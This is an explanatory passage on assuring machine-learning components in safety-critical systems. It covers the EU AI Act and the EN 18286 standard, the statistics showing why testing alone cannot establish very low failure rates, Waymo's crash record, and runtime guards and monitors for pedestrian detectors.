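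Model A is much better by every measure of correctness, but patients are ten times more likely to receive a severe overdose from the system that uses it. The hospital would do best to put model A behind the circuit.

Model B can still cause harm with the circuit in place. Too low a dose gives a poor image, which may lead a doctor to miss a tumour or to expose the patient again. A limit that is safe for an adult may be too high for a child. Engineers find such problems by analysing hazards in the hospital rather than by scoring the model. The 2023 edition lets a developer record that the device has a limiter, but someone still has to work out what the limit should be.

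### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 combines both approaches. Its strictest rules for AI systems on the market apply to *high-risk* systems. These include safety components of certain products that EU law already regulates, and AI for listed sensitive uses, such as managing gas and water supplies or marking exams.

| Article | What the provider must do | What the article leaves open |
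|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and test against metrics and thresholds fixed beforehand | The thresholds, and how much remaining risk is acceptable |
| 15 | Achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and state the accuracy in the instructions | What level is appropriate |
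| 17 | Keep a documented quality management system that covers design, testing, data, risk management, monitoring and incident reports | How to organise it, and in how much detail |

Article 9 starts from possible harm, as safety engineers do, while Article 15 names properties of the system, as a quality model does. Neither article sets a numerical threshold. They apply to software that marks exams as well as software that controls gas pressure, so no single error rate could suit both kinds of software.

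EU product law usually sets the aims in legislation and leaves the technical detail to European standards bodies, which can revise a standard more easily than legislators can amend a law. Providers don't have to use these standards, but they have a strong incentive to do so. iTeh Standards' *EN 18286* explains that once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, products that conform to it benefit from a "presumption of conformity" with the corresponding legal requirements. A provider that chooses another method has to show for itself that the method is good enough.

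The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The amending law of July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft are largely outside this timetable because the Act leaves them to their own sector laws. Legislators must take the Act's requirements into account when they update those laws.

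### EN 18286 and its unfinished companions

The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, covers Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system in organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, adopted it on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the European Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

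Lagonsin (2026) reports in *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* that organisations using EN 18286 would be expected to formalise responsibilities, document their processes more consistently, and set out how people oversee the AI's decisions. This should leave a record that an auditor can follow. EN 18286 concentrates on providers' duties under the Act, while the earlier ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management of AI more broadly.

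In ISO/IEC 25010, "quality" refers to properties such as reliability, but in EN 18286 it means compliance, according to *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a post about the draft by adamleonsmith. A company could therefore have an excellent quality management system in this second sense and still make a mediocre detector.

The European committee is working on standards in ten areas. Longterm Wiki lists risk management, data sets, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity among them. EN 18286 was the first to be published, so in July 2026 the standards that should add detail to Articles 9 and 15 were still unfinished. Those standards matter most for the questions left open in the table.

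### Certifying the process or the product

Critics of management-system standards object that certification covers how an organisation works, not whether its product is safe. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for setting accuracy limits, keeps records of its tests and reviews them every year, but the limits may still be too low. SMIRK's developers, for example, recorded a failed requirement as met even though their set of documents was complete.

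The objection is correct about EN 18286 but not about the whole Act. The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that a standard addresses, so a provider with a perfect quality management system must still show that its product meets Articles 9 and 15. For most of the listed uses, however, including gas and water supplies, the provider assesses this itself. No independent assessor has to approve the provider's limits before the system goes on sale, even if they are too lenient.

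Defenders reply that good processes are worth checking because many organisations lack them. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, ANEC, a European consumer organisation that helped to develop EN 18286, argues that the standard turns legal requirements into practical, verifiable processes and so gives consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe AI. Lagonsin reports BSI research which found that 65% of business leaders saw tangible benefits from AI but only 24% had a programme for governing it. BSI sells standards, so it has an interest in the result, but Uber's test programme shows that the problem is real. The company had no safety plan, and an audit of its processes could have found this without examining any software.

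A process can also keep working after a product test has gone out of date. In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt (2026) argue that certifying a robot once cannot show that it still complies later, and they point to Article 72 of the Act, which requires providers to monitor their systems after release. They propose measuring how far a system has moved from its certified state. If the surroundings have changed instead, they would certify the system again or revise its permitted operating conditions. They have not tested the scheme, but distinguishing the two kinds of change is useful because an unchanged model can become less safe when its surroundings change.

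A management system prevents some failures that a product test would miss, especially in organisation and monitoring, but it cannot replace a limit on how often a product may fail. Providers can now follow EN 18286 to organise their risk management and testing, but they still have to justify their own thresholds for Articles 9 and 15 until the companion standards arrive. Those standards may only describe how to choose a threshold, because the acceptable error rate for a component depends on the system around it.

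## The argument that testing alone cannot assure a learned component

Once a developer has settled on an acceptable failure rate, it still has to show that its system meets it. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024, revised June 2025) argue that running a system for a long time and counting its failures cannot show this for the most critical systems, and that trained components rule out the usual way around the problem. Bloomfield, at City, University of London, and Rushby, at the California research institute SRI, both come from dependability engineering, which studies how to build systems that rarely fail and how to justify confidence in them.

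Their argument has five steps:

1. The most critical systems may fail only about once in a billion hours.
2. No developer can test a system for long enough to show this.
3. The rest of the confidence has to come from understanding how the system works, which gives engineers reason to believe that it has few faults or none.
4. Nobody understands a trained model that well, because its behaviour comes from examples and its inner workings are opaque.
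5. The safety case should therefore rely as little as possible on the trained model and as much as possible on simpler components that guard it.

Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective. They contrast it with a "trustworthiness" perspective, in which developers try to make the model itself reliable and show that it is, as in AMLAS. They accept that many systems need some of both.

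### How long a test has to run

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of *r* failures an hour. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−rn). A tester who has seen no failures can rule out the rate *r* with 95% confidence if a system that bad would have had only a 5% chance of such a clean run:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

| Limit to show | Hours needed without a failure | What that means |
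|---|---|---|
| One failure in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 100 cars, 300 hours each |
| One failure in a million hours | 3 million | 1,000 cars, 3,000 hours each |
| One failure in a billion hours | 3 billion | One system for about 340,000 years |

The Chinese and American project on AI in cars starts from the limit in the top row, and a carmaker could test against that limit in a month. The arithmetic therefore rules out testing only for the strictest limits.

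The strictest limit comes from aviation, where regulators require that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated that a rate of one failure in a billion hours still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, so the limit is not excessive.

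In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testers would have to wait to see a single failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its top integrity level but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

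Butler and Finelli also found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. Their flight computer handles ten inputs a second. If a system received only one input a month, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target would take 16 days. An emergency shutdown system that acts only a few times a year is therefore much easier to test than a system that controls something continuously. But Butler and Finelli warn that slower systems usually need longer for each input, and testers also have to check every answer.

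The formula assumes that the tests sample real conditions in the right proportions, that testers recognise every failure, and that conditions stay the same afterwards. All three assumptions are doubtful for a camera on a public road. A single failure during the test raises the number of tests needed from about 3/r to 4.7/r, so Bloomfield and Rushby exaggerate when they call the new number "astronomical". The greater difficulty is that developers usually respond to a failure by changing the system.

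### Why retraining restarts the count

Littlewood and Strigini point out that repairing a program after it fails in testing can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. Testers have to run the repaired program for a long time again to be confident that it is even as reliable as it was before the failure.

Statisticians have tried to avoid this by extrapolating from the trend in reliability as programmers remove faults. The trend flattens because the faults that cause the most frequent failures are usually found and removed first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, after 40 failures the total test time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trends for six experimental programs to the aviation target. They found that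 the last fault that had to be removed to reach the target would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find, depending on the program.

Retraining is harder to justify than an ordinary code fix. A programmer who changes one line can often show which functions the change affects. Retraining can change every parameter, so a detector retrained to recognise wheelchair users may get worse at recognising cyclists in the rain. A fixed set of test images would reveal a large decline but not a new failure that happens once in a million hours.

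If a company has 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, and it retrains the model every month, each version is driven for about 300,000 hours. If there are no failures, this supports a failure rate of at most one per 100,000 hours. A bigger fleet or less frequent updates would help, but the company would need 10,000 times as many hours on each version to support a limit of one failure per billion hours.

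### What prior evidence can add

Regulators certify aircraft software without testing it for 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that regulators combine a feasible amount of testing with confidence from how engineers designed and checked the software. The method for combining the two is called conservative Bayesian inference. If engineers are 95% confident that a program has no faults, and it then runs for *n* hours without failing, it will probably run for another 10*n* hours without failing.

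A simple version of the calculation shows where this result comes from. Let *c* be the engineers' confidence that the program has no faults, and suppose that otherwise it fails at some rate *r*. After *n* hours without a failure, the chance that it fails in the next 10*n* hours is:

P = (1 − c) × e^(−rn) × (1 − e^(−10rn)) ÷ (c + (1 − c) × e^(−rn))

The numerator is the chance that the program has faults, passes the test and then fails, and the denominator is the chance that it passes the test. The method is conservative because it assumes the value of *r* that makes P largest.

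| Confidence before the test that there are no faults | Highest chance of failure in the next 10*n* hours |
|---|---|
| 95% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 10% | 84% |

Most of the reassurance in the first row comes from the engineers' prior confidence. Before any testing, the chance of a failure could not exceed 5%, and the test lowers this only to 3.6%. If the engineers are overconfident, a test of this length does little to correct them.

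Developers can also spread the work over time, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. A new system might run for only 100,000 hours in its first year because few customers have it, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough for that year. The first year's record then serves as evidence for the second year's larger fleet, and so on. Koopman objects that early customers bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but reply that the estimated risk is acceptable at every stage. Bootstrapping also requires developers to account for software updates and changes in the surroundings, since either can make the earlier record irrelevant.

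None of this helps much with a pedestrian detector. A detector that misses one person in 100 certainly has faults, so *c* is zero and the calculation gives no assurance. A developer could start from a weaker belief, for example that a retrained model is no worse than the last one, and carry over some of the old model's record. But the developer would need evidence for that belief, and retraining doesn't supply any. The method is better suited to a simple guard, because engineers can examine one closely enough to believe that it has no faults.

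### Waymo's 271 million miles

Cars with trained perception have now driven far enough to test part of the argument. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US urban areas, compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
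|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

Waymo analysed its own record, but it published the data, and an outside study reached a similar result. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an insurer-funded American road safety institute, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. Waymo's figures cover only city streets, not motorways, and its cities get little snow. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance.

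Within those limits, the difference is too large to be explained by chance. With only three serious crashes, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.03 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. This is good evidence that a system built around trained components can be safer than the average driver. However, the evidence applies to the whole system, including its maps, its several kinds of sensor and the staff who advise the cars remotely, rather than to any one model.

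Deaths are too rare to support the same conclusion. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the United States has a little over ten fatal crashes per billion miles. By the 3/r rule, a company needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars are no worse than that. Even if Waymo's record contained no fatal crash, its 271 million miles would fall slightly short, and Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

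| Target for fatal crashes | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|
| Human average, about 10 per billion miles | 300 million |
| Ten times better | 3 billion |
| 100 times better | 30 billion |

Which row applies depends as much on public opinion as on engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even a tenth of Germany's 3,200 annual road deaths would be "a disaster" if driverless cars caused them. They conclude that the target could plausibly be 100 or 1,000 times better than human drivers. Road experience can soon show whether cars are as safe as people, but it can't show in any reasonable time whether they meet a target that strict. At an average of 30 mph, Waymo's whole record comes to about 9 million hours. Even with no failures, that would support an upper limit of one failure per 3 million hours.

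Waymo also combines all its software releases in these figures. The company defends this as normal practice in vehicle safety research, which is fair for measuring how the service has performed so far, but the combined figures don't show whether the latest release is safe. For that, Waymo relies on its safety case and on tests before release. A single release would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it has a lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers. Less severe injury crashes are common enough to reveal a large decline in safety within a few million miles, but by then the cars would already have injured people.

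### Whether anyone can understand a trained model

The argument also depends on how much confidence engineers can gain from understanding a system. The designers of the Airbus at Warsaw understood their logic completely and still got it wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the safety record of commercial aircraft justifies the approach. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a research agenda from an expert committee, estimates from 2022 figures that someone who flew every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. But that record also reflects trained pilots, prompt incident reports and regulators who ground faulty aircraft, so it doesn't show how much of the safety comes from examining the software.

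Research on interpretability aims to make trained models understandable. Bloomfield and Rushby note that researchers have linked some groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but they consider this far short of what assurance requires. Explanations already help engineers find particular faults. The National Academies describe a model that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. Once engineers know this, they can add pictures of dogs in snow to the training data. But finding one shortcut doesn't show there are no others, and a safety engineer needs to know that a property holds in every circumstance the system will meet.

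Engineers have proved properties of the small ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks over whole ranges of inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby's claim that nobody understands trained models well enough therefore goes too far for networks with a few numerical inputs, but it is still sound for networks that process camera images. The National Academies found that verification methods were orders of magnitude behind current perception models, and that realistic changes such as bad weather often don't fit the simple mathematical descriptions of image changes that the methods use.

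### What a guard has to perceive

A runtime monitor, or guard, compares a trained component's output or planned action with a safety rule while the system is running, and triggers a safe response if the check fails. Bloomfield and Rushby's simplest example is a drone that must stay within a block of airspace. A trained model flies the drone, while a conventional navigation system tracks its position and overrides the model if the drone is about to leave. Engineers only have to show that the navigation and the override work, as with an interlock on a chemical reactor.

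A car's guard can use ordinary physics to check whether a planned path passes too close to a pedestrian. But it needs the pedestrian's position, which usually comes from a trained detector. If the guard uses the same detector as the rest of the car and the detector misses someone, the guard will approve a path that hits them. Bloomfield and Rushby say that such a guard cannot give strong assurance, however carefully engineers have verified its calculations.

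One possible solution is a guard with no trained perception, such as a radar system that brakes for any object ahead. Engineers can examine it thoroughly, but it would brake hard for harmless objects and address only one kind of crash, running into something ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted human drivers' crashes into 37 categories. A guard with its own trained perception could act earlier and more gently, but its developers would have to assure that learned component too.

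Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose layers, as in a nuclear power station, where a limitation system tries to correct a problem before the shutdown system has to act. Suppose a car's main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A second trained system, which doesn't try to identify objects, treats it as an obstacle and changes lanes. The simple emergency brake acts only if the car is still heading for the object. The second layer needs only modest assurance, because its purpose is to make emergency braking rare enough to tolerate.

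This is a sensible design, but its last layer still has to recognise every serious danger, which a forward radar doesn't do. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest fitting several simple backups, each for a narrow set of conditions such as slow traffic or motorway driving, with another component to choose between them. They report no tests of this idea. It can be easier to change the system's task. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus on its own fenced track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians in traffic.

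### A monitor that caught 29 of 31 failures

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a monitor for a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. They were looking for silent failures, in which the detector gives a wrong output without any sign of error. The monitor enforces a single rule that while a pedestrian is within 30 metres, the detector must report them with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. Yang and Wang wrote the rule in a formal language and automatically generated the monitor's code from it. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much computing time as the detector.

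They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians.

| | Ordinary scenarios | Difficult scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the detector broke the requirement | About 1% | 31 of 100 |
| Monitor's result | No false alarms | Caught 29 of the 31 |

In one run, low sun blinded the camera and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because someone it had been tracking had vanished without leaving the area. It needed no perception of its own, because such a disappearance from the output is suspicious whatever the cause.

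In both runs where the detector missed the pedestrian, it confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and suggest a new rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian "statue". A program can check this rule in a simulator, which has a record of which objects are people. A car on the road has no such record, so a monitor there would need a second way of recognising pedestrians. A better rule alone therefore won't close the gap, which is in perception.

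The 94% catch rate is also less impressive than it looks. Yang and Wang counted a failure when the detector broke the same requirement that the monitor checks, so a high score was likely. With only 31 failures, the true rate could be as low as 79%. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, as they acknowledge. A car that braked for no reason on one trip in 28 would be unacceptable. They also did not measure whether the car could have avoided a collision after the monitor detected a failure.

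### Two detectors instead of one

Another reply is to use two different detectors and hope that they don't fail together. If each misses one person in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both miss only one person in 100 million. Butler and Finelli rejected this calculation for ordinary software in 1993. Separately written programs may fail on the same inputs, and nobody can show by experiment that their failures are independent at such low rates, because that would take at least as long as testing the combined system directly.

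A little dependence between the detectors removes most of the benefit. If the second detector misses 1% of the people the first one misses, because they are hard for any camera to see, both fail once in a million instead of once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of a case where both detectors could fail. In San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless Cruise taxi, which then dragged them several yards. Such a scene is unlikely to have been in any developer's test set.

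Different sensors are more likely to be independent than different models, since fog and darkness affect a camera and a radar differently. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that varied components are generally more reliable than single ones, but they object to claiming a particular number for the improvement.

### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby also developed Assurance 2.0, which changes how developers write the safety case. Its main addition is the *defeater*, a reason a claim might be false. Developers must look for defeaters and either answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They aim for a case that no credible new information would overturn.

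For Yang and Wang's monitor, the claim might be that it detects every case where the detector loses a pedestrian. Two defeaters are that the detector may give the person a different label or may never detect the person at all. Writing these down prevents a developer from presenting the 94% as if it covered every kind of miss, though it doesn't improve the monitor.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to end-to-end driving with Wayve, a British self-driving company. Chen and colleagues found that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to divide a large claim into smaller ones, so a team can leave out something important without noticing. They divide the work into requirements, testing and the period after release, then examine each under six headings borrowed from factory quality control, such as people,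 methods and measurement. This makes omissions less likely, but it doesn't answer Bloomfield and Rushby's original argument, because rebutting a defeater such as "the test was too short" still requires evidence that nobody can collect.

### The National Academies' research agenda

The National Academies take a middle position. They contrast an image classifier that is right 97% of the time with a safety target of one error in a billion, and conclude that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone, so engineers have to build safe systems from components that will never be perfect. The comparison is loose because the classifier's accuracy is measured per image, whereas safety targets are usually set in dangerous failures per hour. Pai's taxiway system, for example, could tolerate a detector that missed one image in ten, provided the misses were independent.

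Unlike Bloomfield and Rushby, the committee also wants to improve the trained components themselves. Its agenda lists ten research gaps, including tools for specifying data, explanations that work for large models, and ways to test a complete system throughout its life. One aim is a model that gives reliable estimates of its own uncertainty, so that a car could slow down when it can't identify an object ahead. This would make guards more useful, because the model could hand over control when its uncertainty was high, before it made a mistake.

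According to the National Academies committee, a trained model learns only the features it needs to tell its training examples apart, so it may not detect that an object is new if it differs only in some other feature. Developers can test a novelty detector on unfamiliar objects they have collected, but they have to assume that these resemble the ones the system will encounter later. The committee concludes that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

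They therefore recommend that developers continually detect new kinds of object in service, collect data on them and retrain the model. On an open road this is probably unavoidable, but the count of failure-free hours restarts each time the model is retrained. A simple guard that does not change with the model can keep accumulating failure-free hours, which is a practical reason for Bloomfield and Rushby's design even if trained models become much better.
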